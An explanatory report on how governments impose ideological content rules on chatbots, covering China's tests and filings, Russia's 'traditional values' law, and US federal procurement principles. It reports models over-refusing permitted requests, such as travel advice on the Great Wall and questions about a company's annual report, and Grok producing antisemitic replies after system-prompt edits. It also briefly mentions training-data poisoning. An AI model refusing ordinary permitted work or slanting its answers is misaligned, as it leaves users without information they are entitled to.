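# Government mandates on the ideological content of AI outputs and their epistemic costs

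## How a content rule reaches what a chatbot says

Several governments now set rules for what AI systems may say about politics, history and society. A content mandate is a government rule, purchase condition or official demand about the values, viewpoints or factual claims in AI outputs. China requires AI services to uphold an official list of "core socialist values". The US federal government requires the language models it buys to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The dispute over such mandates is partly about their epistemic cost, meaning any resulting loss in what people or institutions can find out, know or check.

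A chatbot is a product built on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. A chatbot has several parts, and a content rule can act on any of them.

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, asked Qwen, the chatbot of the Chinese company Alibaba, "Who is the leader of China?" and recorded the data that passed between Alibaba's servers and the browser. The model correctly named Xi Jinping and mentioned his position in the Communist Party, but the user was left with a notice about a connection problem and a warning that the output might be inappropriate. The answer was removed after the model produced it, at the last of four points where a rule could have changed the outcome.

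### From the training text to the screen

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection and adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) after each error. This is how a model comes to connect "leader of China" with a name. A content rule can take effect at this stage if developers remove documents from the collection beforehand. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how methods for making models safe can also serve censors, rank this as the most expensive and deepest form of control, since a model cannot state a fact that was missing from its training text unless someone supplies it later. Complete removal is probably impossible, though. Ablove and colleagues point out that the collections are too large to clean fully and that models sometimes generate new objectionable statements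 on their own.

A state can also shape training text without giving AI developers any orders. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. To test the effect of such text, they further pretrained a version of Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The retrained model answered no when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the original had answered yes.

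A freshly pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further. This post-training shapes how the model answers and what it declines to answer. Typically, the developer first trains the model on examples of good replies. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. Written guidelines can replace many of the raters. Whoever chooses the examples, raters or guidelines therefore shapes the model's behavior, and a regulator can intervene in these choices. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator has providers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline.

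Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. Lin also argues that the pretrained model was never neutral, because its text already carried the norms and gaps of the people who wrote it. Still, altering the weights need not erase the facts. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) examined nine downloadable models and describes four different responses to questions in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, where troops killed protesters in 1989. One model gave party propaganda, one gave the facts, one made something up and one changed the subject. In three of the four models that Frank studied most closely, accurate knowledge was still present, but post-training had changed whether it appeared in the answer.

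The system prompt is much easier to change. It consists of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight, and can rewrite in minutes. In the best-known case, which involved no government, Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently through edits to its system prompt. Ball and Hackemann recount that one new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and that Grok went on to produce antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

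The last stage is the output filter, separate software that blocks or replaces a model's answer before the user sees it. Such a filter caught Qwen's reply about Xi. Similar software can screen the question before the model receives it. Ablove and colleagues asked five Chinese services 80 sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, five times each. When asked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese, four services blocked the question before generating any answer. Blocks on questions hardly varied between runs, but blocks on answers varied more. Of 349 questions that lost an answer at the output stage, only 29 lost it in all five runs, which would make sense if the filter reacts to the wording of each answer. Providers add such filters because trained refusals are unreliable and providers are under a strict legal duty.

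The distinction between weights and surrounding software matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that restrictions in the weights go with every copy, while restrictions in the serving system apply only to the provider's own service. A downloaded copy therefore keeps the effects of pretraining and post-training but not the provider's system prompt or filters. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found restrictions in the weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A downloaded copy, run without the company's servers, declined to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and recited the official position on Taiwan.

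Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the opposite. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) sent it questions about company annual reports. Moonshot's own interface rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the identical requests all got answers through a third-party route. Restrictions in the weights are not permanent either. Lin notes that independent groups have modified R1 to answer political questions while keeping most of its ability. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, and often cannot tell whether a failure to answer comes from the weights or from a filter.

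### What a rule can demand and how a government enforces it

Content mandates differ in how much they restrict a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under a rule to express approved values, the chatbot has to present the events as the state prefers. A rule to avoid named viewpoints is looser and allows any answer that does not, for example, argue that the killings discredited one-party rule. A neutrality rule requires an answer that favours no side, so somebody has to decide what the sides are and where the middle lies. A rule against specified falsehoods forbids only particular statements, such as the claim that nobody died. One law can combine these rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require approved values and, in the same article, prohibit content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system.

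Governments can enforce a content rule in different ways, regardless of its wording. The strongest is to require a regulator's approval before a service opens to the public. In China, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia. A purchase condition, such as the American principles, binds only companies that want to sell to the government, and in theory they can still sell a different product to everyone else.

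Legal liability works through penalties after the fact. Liu and colleagues argue that it tends to make companies block too much, because a company that is punished for letting too much through, but not for blocking too much, has more reason to block broadly than to copy the censor's finer distinctions. Informal pressure includes public complaints, private requests and hints about future treatment. Ball and Hackemann give the example of the Trump administration pressing technology companies to drop instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion.

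Any of these measures may affect users outside the country or contract it was meant for. Maintaining separate versions of a model costs money, and Ball and Hackemann warn that a developer may prefer to apply the strictest customer's rules to all its users.

### What can be lost

A mandate can harm research by preventing scientists or scholars from investigating, publishing or checking something they otherwise could. The historical evidence concerns enforced doctrine, a claim about the world that a state or church requires scholars to accept and punishes them for disputing. The Soviet Union, for example, enforced Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity in this way.

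A separate harm is that ordinary people end up knowing less, or believing more that is untrue. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, expect this harm to fall on the least informed. People who already know about a banned subject often ask about it to test the system, whereas people who do not know about it ask to learn.

A content rule may also make the model less reliable, including on topics the rule doesn't cover. Lin reports that a politically sensitive sub-question inside a longer prompt can make DeepSeek-R1 drop its usual step-by-step reasoning.

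These harms can occur separately. The filter on Qwen kept a correct answer from a user but did not change the model's weights, so its mathematical ability was unaffected. A chatbot that misleads the public about history may do little harm to a historian who can consult the archives.

A content rule can produce omission, falsehood or spillover in a single answer. The most obvious omission is a refusal to answer. Other omissions are harder to spot. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote about lawful management and a clean online space but left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for such omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answer. Pan and Xu also give an example of falsehood, in which a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned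 Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Spillover is a rule's effect on subjects or tasks it was not aimed at. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near that section praise Mao Zedong. In Spörer's test, two services blocked financial questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose annual report mentions business disruption from the Hong Kong protests.

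Researchers often measure refusals, because they are easy to count, or slant, which is a model's tendency to favour one political side in its answers. The two can move in opposite directions. Across three generations of one model family, Frank found that refusals fell from 25% to zero while slant towards the Chinese Communist Party's account, as scored by another AI model, rose to the top of the scale. Someone counting only refusals would have concluded that the models had become less restricted.

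### The missing comparison

Without any mandate, a chatbot would still decline some requests and its answers would still lean in some direction, because its developer would still choose the training examples, raters and system prompts. Grok's instructions, for example, came from its developer, not a government. The effect of a mandate is therefore the difference between a model's answers under it and the answers the same developer's model would have given without it.

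Ignoring the second half of that definition leads to mistakes. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, many of which DeepSeek-R1 would not answer. But o3-mini-high, from the American company OpenAI, refused about 83% of them too. Many of the prompts were requests for something harmful that happened to involve China, and most developers train their models to decline such requests regardless of country.

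Researchers cannot observe the model a developer would have built without the mandate, so they use substitutes, most obviously models from other countries. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the others less than 3%. Different training text, different customers or tighter budgets might explain this gap, so the study included two checks. Switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, which suggests that training text is not the whole explanation. The gap also shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which should not have happened if the Chinese models were simply less capable or more likely to refuse questions in general. Regulation seems to explain much of the gap, but Pan and Xu state that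 their study does not establish causation. Liu and colleagues observe that a model's country of origin reflects its data, architecture and design choices as well as its regulation.

Foreign models are also an imperfect baseline, because the state may have some influence on them even though they are outside its regulator's reach. Waight and colleagues found that commercial American models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, and they trace this to state media in the training text.

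Comparing models from before and after a rule took effect, instead of models from different countries, has other problems. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's sample from before the 2023 measures took effect, refused far less often than the later ones, but its academic origins may explain its openness just as well. Informal pressure is even harder to study this way, because it often has no date and a developer may comply before anyone asks.

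Liu and colleagues change only the country in a request, which avoids comparing developers. The Chinese-developed models refuse more often when that country is China. This is good evidence of what a model will refuse, but it cannot show whether the refusals come from a law, a cautious manager or the training text.

Even the measurement can be wrong if testers confuse a model with the service around it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China that were meant for its model Kimi K3. Because the service blocked these prompts, the result is very little evidence of what Kimi K3 would have answered.

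Most people in the debate over content mandates hold one of four views. Defenders of state values believe that a technology used by millions should uphold its country's values and social order, and that the state may define them. Defenders of neutral purchasing want the government to buy only models that do not push an ideology, and would let other buyers choose for themselves. A third group would ban only specific, demonstrable falsehoods. Opponents of any official line believe that no government should decide which claims or viewpoints a model may express, because the government's own mistakes would then become the hardest to correct.

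## The case for requiring state values: China and similar rules

The first argument for requiring state values is that generative AI reaches so many people. China had 602 million users in December 2025, nearly 43% of the population and more than double the number a year earlier (People's Daily Online, 2026). Chinese regulators pay special attention to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning services that can shape what many people think or move them to act together. A chatbot that answers much of the population resembles a school textbook more than a private conversation, and most states claim some say over textbooks.

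Official texts present the resulting duty as protection. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are the country's main rules on chatbots. Their stated purposes are healthy development, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations, and they give equal weight to development and security. The reasoning is that a false rumour or a call to violence can do harm before anyone corrects it, so a government responsible for public order has a reason to act before the model's reply reaches the user.

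On grounds of sovereignty, the argument also covers foreign services. In July 2026 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released a revised draft of its general internet rules for comment in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Under the draft, every online information service would follow the leadership of the Communist Party and take core socialist values as its guide. The state would also monitor and act against services, inside China or abroad, that harm the country's security or public interest. *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), from the business newspaper Yicai, listed new provisions on AI, including a ban on using algorithms to disrupt online opinion.

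A common reply is that a tool should be neutral and leave values to its user. Xin (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares Chinese and American rules on AI companions in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"). Xin argues that the laws of New York and California treat AI as such a tool. Users decide what sort of relationship to have with it and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. According to Xin, the Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and social relationships, so it asks designers to build values in.

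Xin writes about artificial intimacy, but the same reasoning applies to politics and history. If every model reflects somebody's values, a state that doesn't regulate those values has in effect accepted the developer's. When the developer is foreign, the state's citizens get their account of the world from a company they cannot vote out, sue easily or summon to a hearing.

Defenders are right that no model is neutral, and Lin argues that this is true even of a pretrained model. But that doesn't mean the state should choose a model's values. One could equally conclude that people need many models with different leanings, or that developers should publish the guidelines they train on. Defenders must also argue that the state is better placed than anyone else to choose for everybody, and they base this claim on the state's responsibility for order and security.

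Even if that claim is right, it is about values, and many questions people ask chatbots are about facts. A companion chatbot can follow a rule to encourage lonely users to call their families without withholding any information. But a rule that no answer may harm the nation's image can keep a good deal of information from users, because true statements sometimes harm that image.

### What Chinese law requires before launch

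Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, requires generative AI services to uphold core socialist values. The twelve values are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. These are too broad to grade a chatbot's answer against, so the prohibitions that follow mostly determine what a service may generate. It may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The list of prohibited content also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "false or harmful information".

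Falsehood is thus one of many kinds of prohibited content. Article 4 contains no exception for true statements that harm the nation's image. But it also requires providers to take effective measures to make their content more accurate and reliable, and it imposes duties on discrimination, intellectual property and privacy that would be familiar in most countries.

Article 2 of the Measures contains the defenders' best answer to the charge that such rules stop a country from finding things out. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On paper, a historian at a Chinese university could work with a model that has no political restrictions, as long as the university kept it in-house. The exemption fits the argument from scale, since the state claims a say over what the whole public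 hears but leaves specialists alone. Its practical value depends on whether institutions have unrestricted models. An institution that adopts a model built for the public also gets whatever restrictions the developer trained into it.

Services offered to the public that can shape opinion have to go through official procedures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces these procedures to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, which already required providers of opinion-shaping services to file their algorithms with the regulator and carry out a security assessment. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), generative AI providers now have to make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central regulator and one for the service itself with the provincial office.

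Developers whose apps call someone else's filed model face a lighter requirement, which is to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. Once live, the app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The more demanding review is therefore done once, on the model, and its result applies to every product built on that model.

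### How a model passes

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, but its introduction links it directly to filing and registration. The drafting bodies included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's internet emergency response centre, and several companies that are themselves subject to the tests: Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

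The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of other people. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical or financial services. Only three of the 31 are about the political order itself: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or instability. CSET made a similar distinction in its introduction to the standard's 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It said that regulators internationally recognise many of the risks listed there, whereas the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history were particular to the country's censored internet.

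Checks begin with the training text. Before collecting from a source, the provider samples it and may not use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The remaining text goes through a filter. Inspectors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean, and at least a tenth of the whole collection with software, of which 98% must be clean. A provider that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard gives no ratio. The standard counts text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign.

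The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to socialist values and at least 100 for each type of discrimination. The keywords help to screen training text, users' questions and the model's answers. The service must suspend access for users who keep entering forbidden material.

The examination of the model itself uses three banks of questions, which need monthly updates.

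| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions on China's system, history, culture and other subjects | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

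The commonly reported figures of 2,000 questions, 90% acceptable answers and 5% wrongful refusals are correct, though 2,000 is the size of the question bank, not the number of questions a model must face. The 90% mark has more legal weight because it is in the main text, while the bank sizes and refusal percentages are in an appendix of methods "for reference". The main text does state the same duty on refusals more bluntly, requiring a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek forbidden content and to answer all others.

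With the smallest permitted samples, a model can give at most 100 risky answers in 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer come from a bank with at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying in its service.

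A model cannot pass with a filter alone, because the 90% mark applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's own output before any further processing. A developer whose model fails has to change the model, most likely in post-training, and the standard recommends using the test questions themselves for that training. This gives developers a reason to build restrictions into the weights.

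The limit on refusals matters most for what the public learns. Without it, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question. A refusal contains no subversion or insult to the nation, so such a model would pass the tests for safe content and for questions it should refuse. It would fail only the test of questions it should answer, where it would refuse all 300 when the maximum allowed is 15.

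Suppose an examiner asks what caused the famine under Mao Zedong around 1960. Chinese history is on the list of subjects a model should discuss, so a refusal counts towards the 15 allowed. A frank answer about the Party's responsibility might be judged to harm the national image, and would then count towards the 100 risky answers allowed. An answer that follows the official account counts towards neither limit. Over thousands of such questions in training and testing, a developer who wants to pass will steer the model away from refusing and towards giving the approved answer.

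The ceiling on refusals pushes developers towards official accounts only where an accurate answer could count as a risk. Plain, accurate answers about rivers, festivals or health carry no such risk, and there the ceiling does what its defenders would hope, by stopping nervous companies from blocking ordinary questions. Frank found that refusals disappeared from one model family while its slant towards the Party's account grew. One would expect this from such an incentive, but the finding does not show that the tests caused the change. Developers also do not always respond this way. Ablove and colleagues found that some services still block questions about Tiananmen Square outright.

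The standard is much weaker on accuracy. Providers are supposed to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which can differ from each other. For an ordinary chatbot, the assessor only has to confirm from the technical documents that the provider has measures to improve accuracy. There is no bank of factual questions and no pass mark for correct answers. A model that answers a history question vaguely or changes the subject still passes the test of questions it should answer, because it has not refused.

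Specialised models follow a different rule. The maker of a medical model, for example, may leave subjects such as Chinese history out of the questions the model should answer, but must then include them in the questions it should refuse. This gives makers of specialised models a reason to have them decline political and historical questions altogether.

On paper, the political part of the examination is also less demanding than the totals suggest. The three risks to the political order need only 50 questions each, or 150 out of 2,000 (7.5%). With a bank of the minimum size, a model could fail all 150 and still reach 90%. The refusal test is stricter, since the same three risks make up at least 60 of its 500 questions and a model can miss only 5%. Regulators may well ask for more than the minimum. The sets of prompts to decline that Ball and Hackemann mention would be ten to twenty times the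 size of the standard's smallest bank. CSET, however, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Enforcement from 2025 to late 2026

The filing requirement has not kept AI products off the Chinese market. Providers completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The list grew by 133 services in September and October, almost three times as many as in January and February. Defenders can fairly cite these figures against the claim that the rules stifle the industry. But the public list includes only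 the services that got through, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up or what they changed in their models to succeed.

After an AI product launches, much of the visible enforcement comes through the regulator's "Clear and Bright" campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) describes a three-month campaign in two phases, with the removal of unauthorised AI apps among the early tasks. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and dealt with some 3,700 accounts. The main targets were face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content.

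A larger campaign followed in April 2026 and dealt more directly with the models. Its first phase targeted providers that had not filed their models, platforms with weak filters, and "data poisoning", the planting of harmful text where developers will collect it for training. Officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and took down nine open datasets, as Xinhua reported in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The regional office in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, had companies repeat their tests frequently and improve how their systems judge meaning. Alibaba refined its keyword blocking. Zhipu, another model developer, built a system to catch users whose intentions change over a long conversation.

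By early September the second phase had removed a further 5.6 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists the published cases. Most were of a kind that many governments would pursue: invented disasters, impersonated celebrities, disturbing videos for children, fake accounts and sexual content from chatbots. The cases closest to ideology were AI remakes of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, whose makers had radically changed the classic novels' characters to attract viewers.

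These campaigns are poor evidence that officials punish chatbots for their political answers. Most of the totals concern people's posts on social platforms, and the regulator chooses which cases to publish. Political answers may rarely come up because companies deal with them before filing, or officials may prefer not to publicize them.

China has extended its content rules to AI companions. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality. The draft, heise online reported in *China*, would have required training data to comply with socialist values and embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture". It would also have prohibited content that endangers national honour or unity, as well as emotional manipulation, encouragement of self-harm and designs meant to make users dependent.

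Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by a Tokyo law firm. It covers services that imitate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to maintain an emotional relationship with members of the public. Chatbots that only answer questions are not covered and stay under the Interim Measures. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and the elderly. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the official reasons are again national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Xin's argument from vulnerability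 is most persuasive for these rules, because a companion can harm a lonely user whatever its politics. The argument gives much less support to a rule about national honour, which is in the same article of the draft as the ban on glorifying suicide.

### Russia's "traditional values"

Russia has also adopted a values condition, though a far less developed one. President Vladimir Putin had argued at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign policy forum, that most AI platforms are foreign and that Russia needs "sovereign AI", HSE University in Moscow reported. In July 2026 he signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, lists the law's aims in *Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026): faster development of large models, technological independence, the security of individuals, society and the state, and better public administration.

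The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national". Goncharuk (2026) explains in *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*, published in the government's newspaper, that a sovereign model has to be Russian at every stage of its development, while a national one may use open foreign components. Both need a developer under Russian control, data centres in Russia and official confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Most of these values, listed in a 2022 presidential decree, are general, such as patriotism, mercy and a strong family. But the list also includes historical memory, and a rule about that value could easily come to dictate what models say about past events.

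Parlamentskaya Gazeta describes the confirmation as an obligation on developers of large models. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, states more exactly that developers need the confirmation only if they want sovereign or national status. That status brings state support, access to domestic computing infrastructure and permission to train on copyrighted works without the owners' consent. Another firm, Denuo, accordingly describes the adopted text as mainly an incentive in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

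The confirmation could become mandatory in some sectors. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) points out that the government may name sectors in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. If it named education, for example, every new model in Russian schools would need the confirmation. Models already in use in a named sector on 1 March 2027 could stay until September 2032 if their data remained in Russia.

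As of December 2026, none of this binds developers. The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September, but the conditions for sovereign and national models do not start until 1 March 2027. The law itself sets no specific penalties and leaves the government to decide how to check a model's values. Russian developers may eventually have their models tested with banks of questions, as in China, or may only have to submit paperwork.

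## The case for buying only neutral AI: the United States

President Donald Trump set out his administration's case in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Like China's regulators, he starts with AI's reach. He argues that Americans of all ages will use it to learn and find information, so they need reliable answers. He complains that developers have already built ideology into their models, making them less accurate.

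The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination and to treat them fairly. It defines DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating which races and sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating on either ground, and using concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order gives three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

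The historical pictures match the output of Google's Gemini, which caused a public outcry in February 2024. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. This is good evidence for the administration's claim, since the model got history wrong because its developer had built in a social goal. The other examples support the claim less well. Celebrating every race but one is unequal treatment, and the answer about the apocalypse is a bad moral judgement, but neither is a factual error.

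Three anecdotes also can't show how common such failures are, and Google acted on the pictures without any government rule. Defenders can reply that slant in a summary of a tax bill is harder to spot than an error in a picture of a pope, so an official who relies on the summary may never notice it.

Trump writes that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private marketplace, but that as a buyer it has an obligation not to pay for models that sacrifice truthfulness to an ideology. Similarly, an agency that orders maps can insist that the rivers are in the right place without censoring mapmakers, and a mapmaker who dislikes the terms can sell to everyone else. The comparison works well for accuracy, but a model's neutrality is much harder to check than a river's location, and the comparison works for neutrality only if someone can check it in roughly the same way.

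### The two principles and their exception

The order lets agencies buy only LLMs whose developers followed the two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

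This exception loosens the rule. If an official asks for the strongest case for race-conscious university admissions, the model may write it. A developer could also instruct its model to take a side on a question, provided that users can easily read the instruction. The order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. China's Interim Measures contain no such exception, so a provider there cannot make a prohibited answer lawful by warning users about it. Disclosure also lets readers take a model's leanings into account.

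But the exception appears only in the sentence about developers' judgments, not in the one about "dogmas such as DEI." A strict official could therefore reject a model that openly follows DEI guidelines, while a lenient one would accept it as transparent.

Critics object more strongly to the order's choice of example. A rule that names one side's ideas as dogma is hard to call neutral, and several of the concepts on the order's list are also subjects of research. An analyst at a housing agency might ask whether lenders reject Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. A nervous vendor could tune its model to understate the evidence on discrimination because "systemic racism" is on the list.

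The administration's best reply is that "such as" introduces an example, so the rule also forbids a slant to the right, and that the truth-seeking requirement would oblige the model to report the lending evidence accurately. That reading fits the text, but vendors have to guess how officials will apply an order that gives no example of right-wing dogma, and a cautious vendor will be more careful about offending the right than the left.

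### What vendors must disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and agencies cite the memo as M-26-04. It repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

When an agency seeks to buy an LLM, it must ask the vendor for at least four things:

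- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example when a chatbot will answer the public. It can request the system prompt, the types of output that filters restrict, the results of political bias tests and details of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. An American agency could learn this way that a developer had adjusted a model to pass China's tests. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

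Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Agencies must treat the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date.

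The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there too. It also doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. For free open-source models, agencies only need to carry out their own checks. For image generators, they need only draw on the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. The memo therefore doesn't fully cover the type of tool that made the historical pictures, the administration's best example of ideology damaging accuracy.

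M-26-04 has no equivalent of China's question banks and pass marks. Large developers already publish many of the documents on the basic list, and none of those documents requires a model to give a particular answer. This part of the American mandate probably doesn't reduce users' knowledge and may increase it.

Vought never defines a neutral answer, so a vendor can hand over every required document without knowing whether its model complies. The order told OMB to avoid over-prescription, and defenders have a good reason for this, since a federal list of neutral answers on abortion or immigration would be an official line. But vagueness moves the decision about what counts as neutral from a published text to whichever official reviews the contract, so the government keeps its influence.

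The Department of Energy tried to be more exact in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers. Under the letter's contract clause, a model's default answers may not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The vendor must test for this, where feasible with "prompt pairs", matched questions that differ in their political side. A tester might ask for one speech defending a Republican tax plan and another defending a Democratic plan, then compare the two. The vendor must check compliance again every year and fix systematic bias at its own expense. If it fails to do so in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation.

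The word "systematically" helps vendors, because one odd answer would not break the rule. But the word "viewpoint" creates a problem, because a model that accurately explains how burning coal warms the climate disfavours the viewpoint that it does not. The clause requires both accuracy and equal treatment of viewpoints, but does not specify which takes priority. A sensible official would put accuracy first, but vendors cannot be sure of that.

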